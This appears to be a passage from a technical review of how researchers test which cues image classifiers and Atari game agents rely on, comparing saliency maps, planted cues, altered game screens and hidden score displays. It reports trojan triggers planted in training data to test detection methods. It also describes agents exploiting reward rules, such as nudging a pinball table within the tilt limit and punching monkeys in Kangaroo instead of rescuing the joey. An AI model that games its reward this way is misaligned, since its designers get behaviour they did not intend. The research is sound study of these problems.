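The maps are harder to judge when nobody knows beforehand which cues the agent relies on. Greydanus and colleagues also applied them to an ordinary Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time. As the ball approached, blurring the agent's own paddle affected its scores, while blurring the ball had very little effect. They inferred that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability by making a fixed series of moves.

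But the method blurs only the latest screen, and this agent had a memory, so it could also have worked out the ball's position from earlier screens. Deciding between these explanations would require changing the game itself, as researchers later did with the score display in the game Amidar.

### Looking for an unknown cue

Adebayo and colleagues asked whether explanations help a person who doesn't know what the cue is. They planted a hospital tag, vertical stripes, or a background blur. Their models estimated age groups from X-rays of hands, assessed X-rays of knees, or identified dog breeds. The researchers tested four gradient-based saliency maps and two other kinds of explanation, none of which masks the input.

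They scored each saliency map by comparing it with an ideal map that marks only the cue. On their similarity scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and anything above 0.75 is high. The table gives the results for pictures with the tag.

| Saliency map | Hands, model uses tag | Hands, model ignores tag | Dogs, model uses tag | Dogs, model ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
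| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag whether the model relied on it or ignored it. For dogs, the plain gradient map came closer to the ideal with the model that ignored the tag than with the one that relied on it. A person who already suspected the tag would probably see it highlighted either way. None of the four maps reliably revealed the background blur.

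A person who doesn't suspect that a model relies on the tag may check saliency maps only for pictures without one. Those maps can't mark the tag, so they could reveal the problem only by looking odd in some other way. Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps from tag-reliant and normal models and concluded that the maps gave no usable warning.

Their figures are less clear than that. For three of the four methods, the similarity between the maps was 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak by their own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. But someone checking a real model has no normal copy to compare it with, and two normal models might also differ this much.

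The researchers also tested TCAV, which uses examples of a concept supplied by the user, such as pictures with tags, to measure how strongly that concept affects a model's predictions of a class. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist, the results for normal and defective models were statistically indistinguishable.

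#### The user study

Adebayo and colleagues then recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned a randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues and told the others nothing. The table gives the median ratings for each model, where "defective" means the model relied on a planted cue.

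| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led unwarned participants to reject the defective model, and that only TCAV led warned participants to do so. This is right if rejection means a rating below the middle of the scale. But SmoothGrad and TCAV were of some use, because with either one, the defective model's median rating was a point lower than the normal model's, with or without a warning. Without an explanation, it was never lower.

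The students in the Atari survey had an easier task because they could compare the defective agent with a sound one and the cue was in every frame. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) makes a more optimistic case for some explanation methods. It uses a score meant to compare all types of explanation when the cue is unknown.

### How well masking finds planted cues

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested 16 methods, including plain occlusion, in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted "trojans", hidden associations between a trigger and a wrong answer. For the trojans in this comparison, they pasted a small image, such as a smiley emoji, into one in 3,000 training pictures and gave those pictures an unrelated label. Adding the emoji to new pictures then made the network label them "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time.

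They made saliency maps for 100 pictures with triggers and measured how well each map matched the trigger's true position. The baseline was a simple edge detector, which does not use the network. Occlusion was the only method that consistently beat it. LIME, Shapley value sampling and a few others did slightly better than the edge detector on average.

This is encouraging for masking, but the test conditions favored it. Each trigger was a compact patch covering about 8% of the picture, and Casper and colleagues note that occlusion works poorly on small features, large features and sets of features. They also gave every method pictures that contained the trigger, which a person looking for an unknown cue might not have.

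Zhou and colleagues found another weakness when they tested LIME, SHAP (which approximates Shapley values) and three other methods on networks that had to use a planted cue to tell similar bird species apart. When the cue's region covered 40% of the picture, SHAP, the best of the five, assigned an average of 69% of the importance to that region, compared with 40% for a random map.

The methods also tended to detect a watermark better when it was present than when its absence had led to a negative answer. LIME covers parts of a picture, which can hide a watermark but can't add one. Inserting the watermark into pictures without one would reveal this kind of reliance directly.

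Newer benchmarks try to define the correct explanation more precisely. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) built on a collection of computer-drawn birds. A researcher can generate a bird without wings instead of covering the wings with a grey patch. The wings' true importance is defined as the change in the model's output when they are missing. They extended this approach to black-and-white images, tables and time series, and found significant limitations in nine widely used explanation methods.

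However, this right answer comes from a removal test, so the benchmark counts redundant cues as unimportant. Schwenke and Atzmueller (*Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, 2025) instead use data that follow logical rules built from "and" and "or". Every saliency method they analysed sometimes missed necessary information.

### Faint, diffuse and natural cues

Most planted cues are compact and easy to see. Clark and colleagues warn that conspicuous cues may make explanation methods look better than they are, and note that the important objects in Atari games also stand out from plain backgrounds. The hint pixels are an extreme case because they stay in one place and show the expert's preferred action in every frame.

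Evidence is mixed on whether attribution methods locate a planted cue better when it is more visible. Zhou and colleagues found that SHAP marked more visible watermarks better, but saw no consistent trend for other cues and methods. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that making a trigger more visible did not help attribution methods locate it.

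Cues that cover the whole picture are a clearer problem for masking. In a lightness experiment, Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on these scored 0.97 on similar pictures, but only 0.64 when dark and light pictures were equally common in both classes. No square could have covered the lightness cue, which caused a much larger drop than the watermark had. The experimenters measured its effect by changing the lightness of the test pictures.

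In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (November 2026), Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel compare local and diffuse cues in one benchmark. The task is to recognise clothing placed on photographic backgrounds. The planted cue is a coloured square in the corner, the type of background, or a tint over the whole picture. To measure what a network relies on, they subtract its accuracy on the cue alone from its accuracy on the clothing alone.

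They then tried to stop networks from relying on these shortcuts. Training on pictures with the background removed helped most against the square and against backgrounds that strongly predicted the label, with average accuracy gains of up to 4.8 percentage points. It helped less against the tint, because removing the background leaves the tint on the shirt.

Other networks were trained with a penalty for saliency maps that marked anything but the clothing. The penalty raised the share of importance on the clothing by up to 14 points on average, but raised accuracy by no more than 1.6 points. Training can therefore improve a network's maps much more than its decisions, so a better map isn't good evidence that the network has stopped using the shortcut.

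Networks may also use natural cues less consistently than pasted ones. Casper and colleagues planted some trojans by relabelling pictures that already contained a fork, an apple, a sandwich or a donut. These objects triggered the wrong answer only 31–43% of the time, compared with 92–98% for the pasted patches, even though the relabelled pictures were about twice as common in training. A masking test would therefore have a smaller effect to detect. The researchers ran their saliency comparison only on the pasted patches, so it provides no direct evidence about natural objects.

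Some natural cues are spread over many features. Bender and colleagues describe classifiers that learn to use a person's sex to recognise blond hair, because the training data contain few blond men. The face, hairstyle and clothes can all indicate sex, so covering any one may change the classifiers' predictions very little. Comparing their accuracy on blond men and blond women would be a better test, but only someone who already suspected the cue would think of it.

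*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) presents a method for finding cues without specifying them in advance. The method divides each picture into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance, and tests whether the rankings differ between models across a whole dataset. It should work best for a cue that stays in the same block, such as a corner tag, and less well for one that moves around or covers the whole picture.

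Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before analysing a real model. Developers would train another model that is certain to use a known cue, then check that their chosen method finds it. The planted cue should resemble the one the developers are worried about, since a method that finds a bright tag may still miss a faint tint.

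## Trained game agents tested on altered screens

Researchers have often inferred what a game agent relies on from saliency maps alone when nobody has planted a cue such as the hint pixels. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers that cited the main saliency methods for game agents and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour, spread over 11 papers. In all 46, researchers interpreted the highlighted parts of the screen as what the agent was attending to, and in 40 they also explained what it had learned. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

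Two of those three cases came from a single study. Its researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they placed an extra pellet right beside the route, and the agent didn't eat it. They also turned a triangle of ships in Space Invaders upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. In the third case, researchers suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface for air. They ran more games and found that most of its deaths came from running out of air.

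Greydanus and colleagues made eight of the untested claims, including the inference that their Pong agent made a fixed series of moves. Some of the other claims would be hard to test. One was that an agent had noticed a diver, misunderstood it as an enemy and shot at it, and Atrey and colleagues could not think of an experiment that would refute a claim about misunderstanding. They recommend that claims follow a fixed form, stating which objects are salient, what representation the agent has therefore learned, and what behaviour results. An experimenter can then alter the objects and check the prediction.

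### Three kinds of change

Alterations to the screen change its pixels, and Atrey and colleagues classify them by whether they also change the game's underlying state and the concept a claim is about, such as a tunnel through a wall of bricks.

| Kind of change | Pixels | Game state | Concept | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Adding faint noise to the screen |
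| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Same | Mirroring the scene |
| "Fat-hand" | Change | Changes | Changes | Teleporting the player |

The grey squares and blurs used to make most saliency maps are distortions. They can produce screens that would never appear in the game, and a network's output on such an off-distribution input may be arbitrary. In causal modelling, a "fat-hand" experiment is meant to change one thing but also changes other relevant things. The same alteration can fall into either of the last two classes, depending on the claim being tested. For example, sliding the bricks sideways preserves the tunnel but changes its distance from the paddle.

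To avoid distortions, Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the internal variables. They changed these variables and the game drew the new screen, so there were no blurred patches or stray edges. This method can still produce an unfamiliar screen, because the new game state may never occur in normal play.

### The score display in Amidar

In Amidar, a game that resembles Pac-Man, the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. Saliency maps of an agent trained on the game almost always highlighted the yellow figure that marks the player's position. They often highlighted the displayed score just as strongly, though a player doesn't need it to choose a path.

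Atrey and colleagues considered two explanations. The agent might have learned to associate a rising score with reward. Or it might be using the score to look up its next move. Amidar is deterministic, so an agent that repeats the same moves sees the same scores at the same points of its route. The scoreboard in *Sonic the Hedgehog* could serve as a similar marker of progress. To test whether the agent was using the score as a guide, they altered the number on display in four ways:

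- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 time steps;
- replacing it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 time steps;
- fixing it for the whole game at a number from 0 to 200;
- starting it at 3,000 and subtracting between 1 and 20 at every time step.

They ran each version 50 times and tracked the agent's reward and the saliency of the score display over the first 1,000 time steps. Total reward differed from normal under all four changes, by varying amounts, usually because the agent died early. They single out the two irregular changes, resetting and randomising, as the ones that degraded its play. The saliency of the display stayed very close to normal.

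If saliency tracks the agent's use of the score, changes in saliency should correlate with changes in reward. The table gives this correlation for saliency maps made by masking whole objects, by blurring (the method of Greydanus and colleagues), and by using gradients.

| Change to the score | Object masking | Blurring | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | 0.274 | −0.10 | – |
| Random | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
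| Fixed | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Counting down | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

Even the largest of these correlations accounts for only about 8% of the variation. The paper describes the object-masking correlations as statistically insignificant for all but one change, but according to the p-values in its appendix, only the correlation for the fixed score is insignificant. This discrepancy matters little because the correlations are weak and consecutive moments of a game are not independent observations.

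Altering the display changed the agent's results, so the saliency maps correctly marked it as important, but they did not show how it mattered. A saliency map measures how strongly part of the screen affects the agent's choice of action, not whether that action is good. A false score can therefore affect the choice as strongly as a true one while leading the agent to the wrong move.

The experiment also doesn't settle whether the agent looked up its moves by score. An agent that did so should do very badly with a fixed score, because it would keep finding the same entry. The paper's emphasis on resetting and randomising the score fits an agent that is disrupted by sudden jumps in the score, but the paper plots the rewards without giving numerical values, so it's hard to compare the four changes closely. Altering an irrelevant part of the screen as a control would also have helped.

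### Tunnels and enemies

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Good players open a tunnel at one side so that the ball bounces around behind the wall. Saliency maps highlight this tunnel, which has encouraged the popular explanation that agents learn to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues tested this explanation by moving the brick pattern sideways. If the agent recognised tunnels wherever they appeared, the saliency should have moved with the tunnel, but it weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original saliency pattern.

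The maps evidently depended on where the tunnel was, but they don't show whether the agent aims at tunnels. Testing that would require counting how often it sends the ball into a tunnel in each position.

The third test returned to Amidar, where enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached the player. That would suggest that the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the object-masking maps showed no consistent relation between distance and saliency across the five enemies. Atrey and colleagues report no correlation for the other kinds of map either, but their appendix shows one for the blurring maps. All five enemies were somewhat more salient when closer, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. The impression therefore had some basis in ordinary play, but the correlations mostly disappeared when the experimenters moved the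 enemies nearer or farther themselves, ranging only from −0.13 to 0.13.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, Neuwirth and Riley (2021) suspected that a Pong agent had relied on a spurious cue, using the opponent's paddle as an extra indicator of where the ball was. While building a Pong exhibit for visitors to play, they trained the agent against a programmed opponent that always followed the ball, as the opponent in the Atari game does. After about 6,000 rounds, the agent was frequently reaching the 21 points needed to win. But it did no better than random moves when it played against people, and against an opponent that followed the ball only when the ball was approaching and otherwise moved at random.

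An agent trained from the start against the less predictable opponent never scored more than 15 points in 10,000 rounds. The ball was only two pixels wide, so Neuwirth and Riley tried a larger one, and the resulting agent could compete with a person. This suggests that agents had relied on the paddle partly because the ball was hard to see.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found the same problem by reading an agent's rules. Their agents receive a list of the objects on the screen, compute relations such as the distance between two objects, and choose an action with a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that a person can follow. In Pong, the tree compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers then measured a 99.6% correlation between the vertical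 positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle over 100,000 frames of play. The ball also flickers on the Atari screen, which makes the paddle the steadier signal.

Delfosse and colleagues next tested ordinary neural-network agents, whose rules nobody can read. These agents' saliency maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of a sound player. But when the researchers made the opponent invisible while it kept playing, both the network agents and the readable ones scored about as well as random play. On the normal game they had averaged 16.4 and 17.2 respectively, on a scale from −21 to 21.

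The researchers also trained readable agents without the opponent on their list of objects. These agents averaged 17.5 on the normal game, which shows that a player can win at Pong without seeing the opponent. They also did well with the opponent invisible, but hiding it couldn't affect them because they never received its position.

The network agents had never seen a Pong screen with only one paddle, so their play may have collapsed when the opponent was hidden because the screen was unfamiliar, whether or not they had been using the opponent to locate the ball.

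### An opponent that stays in view

Blüml and colleagues answer this objection with a version in which the opponent is visible but stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. It comes from HackAtari, a collection of altered Atari games. The original games' source code is not public, so HackAtari changes them by overwriting values in the console's memory while the game runs. In this version, it keeps writing the opponent's previous vertical position back into memory until the agent has hit the ball. Every object on the screen looks normal, but the opponent's paddle no longer shows where the ball is.

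The table gives average scores for six training algorithms and for people. DQN was the first algorithm to learn many Atari games from pixels, and C51, i-DQN and MDQN are refinements of it. PPO and IMPALA adjust the policy more directly, and IMPALA was designed to train on many copies of a game in parallel.

| Player | Normal opponent | Still opponent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
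| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 |
| Random moves | −20.6 | −20.6 |

Performance collapsed for agents trained with five of the six algorithms, so a missing paddle can't fully explain the earlier failures. The sixth, IMPALA, showed a small drop that is within the margin of error. Training on ordinary Pong therefore doesn't always produce this shortcut, or at least not one as strong.

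It is unclear why IMPALA held steady. Blüml and colleagues point to features of its training method and note that it uses a more complex network than the other agents. But they describe their PPO network once as the standard design and once as IMPALA-style. If the second description is right, the network is a less likely explanation.

The scores of two PPO agents trained on simplified pictures that mark the game's objects fell only from 18 and 19 to 12. These agents could also see the opponent, so they could have learned the same shortcut. Perhaps they relied on it less because the simplified pictures made the ball easier to detect, as the larger ball had in Neuwirth and Riley's work.

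Even with a still opponent, the screen is somewhat unfamiliar to the agent, because in training the ball was hardly ever at the top while the opponent was at the bottom. This is unavoidable, since an experimenter can separate two features that always go together only by showing a combination that was missing from training. The scores alone don't show whether the agent was following the opponent or was merely confused, but the experimenter can look more closely at its mistakes. An agent that follows the opponent should keep its own paddle level with the motionless one, while a confused agent should move erratically.

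### People as a control

Agents might also score lower on an altered game because it is harder. Blüml and colleagues therefore chose changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty about the same, and checked this with human players. They tested agents on 17 games with one to four alterations each, 32 in all (one passage of the paper says 30). Each type of agent played every version 30 times, ten on each of three random seeds. The reported score is the average of the middle half of these results, so a few unusually high or low scores don't distort it.

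The human comparison used 15 of the games, with one alteration each. The analysis included 128 of the 160 recruits who completed the study, or eight or nine per game. The players were not experts. They practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then took a 15-minute test on it and another on the altered version. A bonus rewarded high scores in both tests.

People scored higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in the altered Bank Heist, which added police cars that chase the player, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze. The table shows some of the results, with the original game's score first and the altered game's second.

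| Game and alteration | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball recoloured red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Frostbite, ice floes lined up and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
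| Seaquest, no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

Every algorithm did worse overall on the altered games. IMPALA did best of the six and stayed above expert human players on average, but it lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15 games used in the human study. The readable agents of Delfosse and colleagues had the smallest overall drop, about 20%.

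To compare players with very different scores, Blüml and colleagues use a relative measure. If M and M′ are a player's scores on the original and altered game, and R and R′ are the scores of random moves on each, then

change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|.

For Pong with the still opponent, this gives about −85% for PPO, −10% for IMPALA and +55% for people. The human figure represents a gain of three points by players who lost heavily both times. The percentage is large because they were barely better than random moves at the start.

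Some of the human gains may also come from the procedure. Everyone played the original game first, so they had up to half an hour of practice before playing the altered one. The instructions may also have helped, since a sample page for Freeway states that all the cars are stopped, which is information no agent received. These advantages can't plausibly explain the largest gains, such as the one in Frostbite, but they could account for much of the three points in Pong. Having some of the players start with the altered game would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the altered game being easier.

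### Shortcut or poor adaptation?

Blüml and colleagues conclude that deep reinforcement learning agents consistently rely on shortcuts. They argue that an agent with the right skills would keep them when the game becomes easier. The human results support the claim that most of the games did become easier, at least for people. But people already know that a red ball is still a ball and that a stopped car is harmless. The same change may be completely unfamiliar to a network, so a drop in its score could simply mean that it adapts badly.

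An earlier experiment rules out another possibility, that the altered games are unsuitable for these algorithms. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) trained some PPO agents on the original games and others directly on the altered ones. On Pong with the still opponent, agents trained on normal Pong scored −12.6 and agents trained on the altered version scored 18.1. In Ms. Pac-Man with a different maze, the corresponding scores were 456 and 2,228. The algorithm could master both altered games when trained on them, but this doesn't show whether the original agents had learned a shortcut or were just bad at adapting.

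In other games, this comparison shows that spurious cues do little to explain a low score. Agents trained on Kangaroo without its dangers scored 0 in that version, as did agents trained on the normal game. Agents trained on Donkey Kong without barrels also scored 0 in the version they trained on. Once the dangers are gone, players earn points only by getting much farther through the level, and an agent that starts with random moves never gets far enough to discover this. Human players, who knew what they were trying to reach, averaged 12,200 in Kangaroo and 50,000 in Donkey Kong.

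The PPO agent's failure in recoloured Breakout may also have a cause other than a shortcut. Turning all the bricks red changed a large part of the screen, yet the agent scored 413, slightly more than its usual 391. Like a control mask, this test shows that a conspicuous colour change doesn't by itself ruin the agent's play. Recolouring the paddle and ball changed far fewer pixels but cut its score to 4. A good player should be watching the paddle and ball, and the agent could probably no longer recognise them. An agent trained on simple object masks, which don't show colour and so solve the recognition problem for it, scored 256, compared with its usual 259.

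The Freeway results give even less support to the idea that the agents share one shortcut. The player guides a chicken across a busy road, and HackAtari has two versions in which all the cars stand still. PPO scored 39 in the version with the cars at the edge and 8 in the other, while IMPALA scored 11 and 35. If both agents relied on the same feature of the traffic, we would expect them to struggle in the same version. They seem instead to have reacted differently to the unfamiliar scenes. An agent might also have learned to wait until an approaching car has passed, which is sensible in moving traffic but leaves it waiting forever when the cars are stopped.

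For Pong, a shortcut is by far the best explanation, and the evidence includes much more than a drop in score. The readable agent's decision tree uses the opponent's height, and network agents fail both when the opponent disappears and when it stops following the ball. No test has yet made the screen look equally odd while leaving the opponent following the ball as usual, for example by changing the background colour. If agents also failed that test, the case for a shortcut would be weaker.

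The other HackAtari results show more generally that high scores on an Atari game don't guarantee that an agent can play a slightly different version of it. Blüml and colleagues list the lack of a common scale of difficulty as a limitation, because it makes the size of a drop hard to interpret. Finding out whether a given drop comes from a spurious cue would take detailed work like that done on Pong.

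### Exploiting a rule of the game

An agent can also play in an unintended way even when it isn't using a spurious cue. Lapuschkin and colleagues, who discovered the horse tag, also studied an agent that played Video Pinball. It got the ball close to a high-scoring switch without using the flippers, then nudged the table to keep the ball rolling back and forth over the switch. Pinball machines "tilt" if a player shakes them too hard, but the agent kept its nudges within the software's limit. Lapuschkin and colleagues noted that it would probably have lost the ball on a real table.

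The agent used only features of the game, and the points it scored were real. Hiding the ball would presumably ruin its play, but it would also ruin a conventional player's, so a removal test couldn't tell the two apart. Lowering the tilt limit could tell them apart, because it would stop the nudging and do little harm to a player who uses the flippers. This would be a state intervention that changes a rule and leaves the screen as it was.

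Kangaroo raises a similar problem. The mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. In the paper on readable agents, Delfosse and colleagues report that trained agents tend to stay downstairs and punch. When the researchers added a reward for moving towards the joey, their agents completed the level. The original agents had learned to do what was rewarded, rather than misreading the screen, and the HackAtari version without monkeys removed the targets they had learned to punch.

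## Agents and reward models trained with a read-out hidden

Hiding the opponent from a trained Pong agent tests what that agent relies on. Researchers also hide part of the screen throughout training, often a read-out such as the score or a timer, so that a new agent can't learn to use it. If the new agent does better in unfamiliar situations than one trained on the full screen, the read-out probably made the other agent generalize worse.

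### The Sonic scoreboard

The formal model of observational overfitting grew out of an experiment of this kind on *Sonic the Hedgehog*. Song and colleagues trained agents on 47 levels, rewarding forward movement, until the agents reached a reward of 5,000. They then tested the agents on 11 new levels. The experiment's three results support different conclusions.

Saliency maps made by blurring highlighted the timer in the top left corner, along with clouds and background textures. The maps show that the timer affected the agent's output, but as with the score in Amidar, they don't show whether it helped or harmed the agent's play.

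Next, the researchers trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it still reached 5,000 on the training levels. The scoreboard therefore contains enough information to do well on those levels, but agents that see the whole screen might not use it.

Only the third result shows harm. Song and colleagues covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. Average reward on new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for a small standard network, NatureCNN, and from 1,130 to 1,250 for the deeper network from the IMPALA algorithm. These gains were about two and three times the standard deviation between runs, which was 40. The paper doesn't give the number of runs, but a black rectangle adds no information, so it is hard to see how it could help except by keeping the agents from learning something that fails on new levels.

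The gain is only about 10%, and test rewards remained far below 5,000, though that comparison is rough because test runs started from various positions within the levels. The scoreboard can't be the main reason for the gap. The clouds and textures may be part of it, since they move backward as Sonic moves forward and the rectangle didn't cover them. It would help to know how the original agents play with the scoreboard covered.

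Song and colleagues also used a cue-only test to compare how well networks memorise. They turned the state of a simple control task into pictures and showed the networks only the part that differs from level to level. NatureCNN could memorise 30 levels but not 50. The IMPALA network could memorise 2 but not 5, and a larger version couldn't memorise even 2. The largest network memorised least and also generalised best in their other tests. This suggests that the choice of network can limit shortcuts, but the Sonic results don't clearly support that, because the IMPALA network gained at least as much from the black rectangle as NatureCNN did.

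### Hiding the score from reward models

The Sonic agents received their reward from the game. When nobody can write down a suitable reward function, researchers can train a reward model, a network that predicts how much reward a situation should earn, and then train an agent to maximise its predictions. The score display in an Atari game nearly reveals the reward that such a model has to predict.

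In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained reward models on people's choices between pairs of clips, each under two seconds long. They replaced the score with a black area in all seven of their Atari games, and blanked out the count of enemy ships in Beam Rider and the speedometer in Enduro.

A game normally ends when the player dies, and a simulated robot's trial ends when it falls over, so the moment either one ends reveals something about the task. Christiano and colleagues hid this off-screen cue from the Atari agents by withholding the signals that a life had been lost or a game had finished, so training ran as one endless game for the agent.

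Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, started from 12 recorded games, ranked from worst to best. Their network assigns a reward to every screen, and R is the total for a recording. The predicted probability that recording B is better than recording A is

exp(R_B) / [exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)].

With totals of 3 for B and 1 for A, this gives 88%. Training adjusts the network until its probabilities agree with the ranking. A network that can see the score could do this by checking how many digits the score has, which is the example Brown and colleagues give for masking it. They also hid the number of lives in every game, and further read-outs in some of them:

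- the sector number and the remaining enemy ships in Beam Rider;
- the lower half of the dashboard in Enduro, which shows the car's position in the race;
- the oxygen meter and the number of divers found in Seaquest;
- the power level and inventory in Hero.

Agents trained on these reward models outscored the best recording in seven of eight games. In Breakout they averaged 221 points against the recording's 32, but in Hero they scored nothing. A network can evidently learn a useful reward from the rest of the screen. However, both teams hid the score as a precaution and did not set out to measure how a reward model would behave with the score visible.

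Hiding read-outs can also remove legitimate evidence. In Seaquest, the oxygen meter helps show how well a game is going, because running out of air kills the player. Hiding can also miss a cue. Brown and colleagues made occlusion maps of their finished Enduro model by covering small squares with the background colour, and found that the odometer still had some influence on the predicted reward. This may have done no harm, since distance is a fairly sensible measure of progress in a race and the Enduro agent scored 587 against 84 for the best recording. Training another reward model with the odometer hidden as well would show whether it did.

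Krauss and Yairi (2025), in *Revealing Human Attention Patterns from Gameplay Analysis for Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to find which parts of the screen influence a player's decisions in six Atari games. They switched off score indicators and other interface elements so that the networks wouldn't rely on them too much.

### Reward models that could see the score

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, left the score on the screen and examined what the reward models learned. They made the task easy by training each model directly on the true reward, with data from games played by an expert agent.

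Michaud and colleagues began with an 11-by-11 grid in which an agent has to reach a goal block in one of two corners. The true reward is 1 when the agent covers the goal and 0 otherwise. The learned reward model was accurate on the original task, but gradient maps suggested that it relied only on the screen after each move, where the goal is no longer visible if the agent has just reached it. They guessed that the model's rule was to output 0 if it detected a goal block and 1 if it didn't.

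Tests on hand-drawn screens confirmed this. With no goal on the screen, the model's output was close to 1. With two goals, one of them covered by the agent, it was close to 0 when it should have been 1. With many goals, it was negative.

They next trained models for Breakout and Seaquest to predict from the last four frames whether the player had just scored. Maps made by blurring highlighted the ball in Breakout but the score display in Seaquest, because the games update their displays at different times. Seaquest updates the score at the same step as the reward, so a model only has to detect changed pixels and needn't read the digits. Breakout updates it one step later, too late to help predict the current reward.

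Michaud and colleagues then ran the trained models on screens without the score. The Breakout model's output stayed the same, but the Seaquest model's became much noisier. The Breakout model serves as a rough control because it had also never been given a screen without a score, so the unfamiliar blank area alone probably doesn't explain the noise in Seaquest.

#### What the agents learned from noisy rewards

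The researchers also trained new agents for 10 million steps on either the true reward or a reward model's predictions. All the reward models had learned with the score visible. The table shows the true reward the agents earned.

| Game | Trained on true reward | Trained on reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746.0 | 712.0 |
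| Seaquest, score removed | 934.0 | 540.0 |

The Seaquest agent trained on noisy predictions still reached 540, which Michaud and colleagues describe as better than random. An agent needs only a reward that is higher, on average, for better play. Suppose the reward model's output averages 0.6 when the agent hits an enemy and 0.2 when it misses, with large random variation around both. Over thousands of shots the variation averages out, and the agent learns to aim.

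Some large changes to a reward make no difference at all to the best policy. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is one. Another is to replace the reward for moving from state s to state s′ with

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the weight the agent gives to rewards one step later. The agent gains by entering a state with a high Φ and loses the gain again on leaving it. But a small change can matter a great deal if it swaps the rewards of the best and second-best outcomes. Michaud and colleagues therefore warn that a saliency map for a reward model can mark features whose loss would barely affect an agent.

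In a version of the grid with two goals, for example, the model's outputs were wrong almost everywhere but still higher on reaching a goal (about 0) than elsewhere (slightly negative). Agents trained on them did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. The same model would fail badly if the grid contained an object that deleted the goals, because the agent would get its reward for touching that object.

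The drop in the left column of the Atari table is harder to explain. Returns fell by 28% in Breakout and 47% in Seaquest, even though removing the display can't change the true reward. The agents in those rows couldn't see the score either, so they may have lost a useful sign of how far the game had advanced. The paper offers no explanation, and it gives one figure per condition without the spread between runs, so part of the difference could be chance. If the drop is real, it fits with the Sonic results, because a scoreboard can help an agent that trains and plays in the same game but harm one that has to play new levels.

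This column also changes how the right one should be interpreted. In Seaquest, removing the score lowered the returns of agents trained on the reward model by 24%, compared with 47% for those trained on the true reward. In Breakout, whose reward model ignored the score, the losses were 37% and 28%. The agents' returns alone would have suggested that Breakout's reward model was the one that relied on the score, when it was Seaquest's. Running the reward models on screens without the score was a much clearer test.

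### Irrelevant inputs in robot tasks

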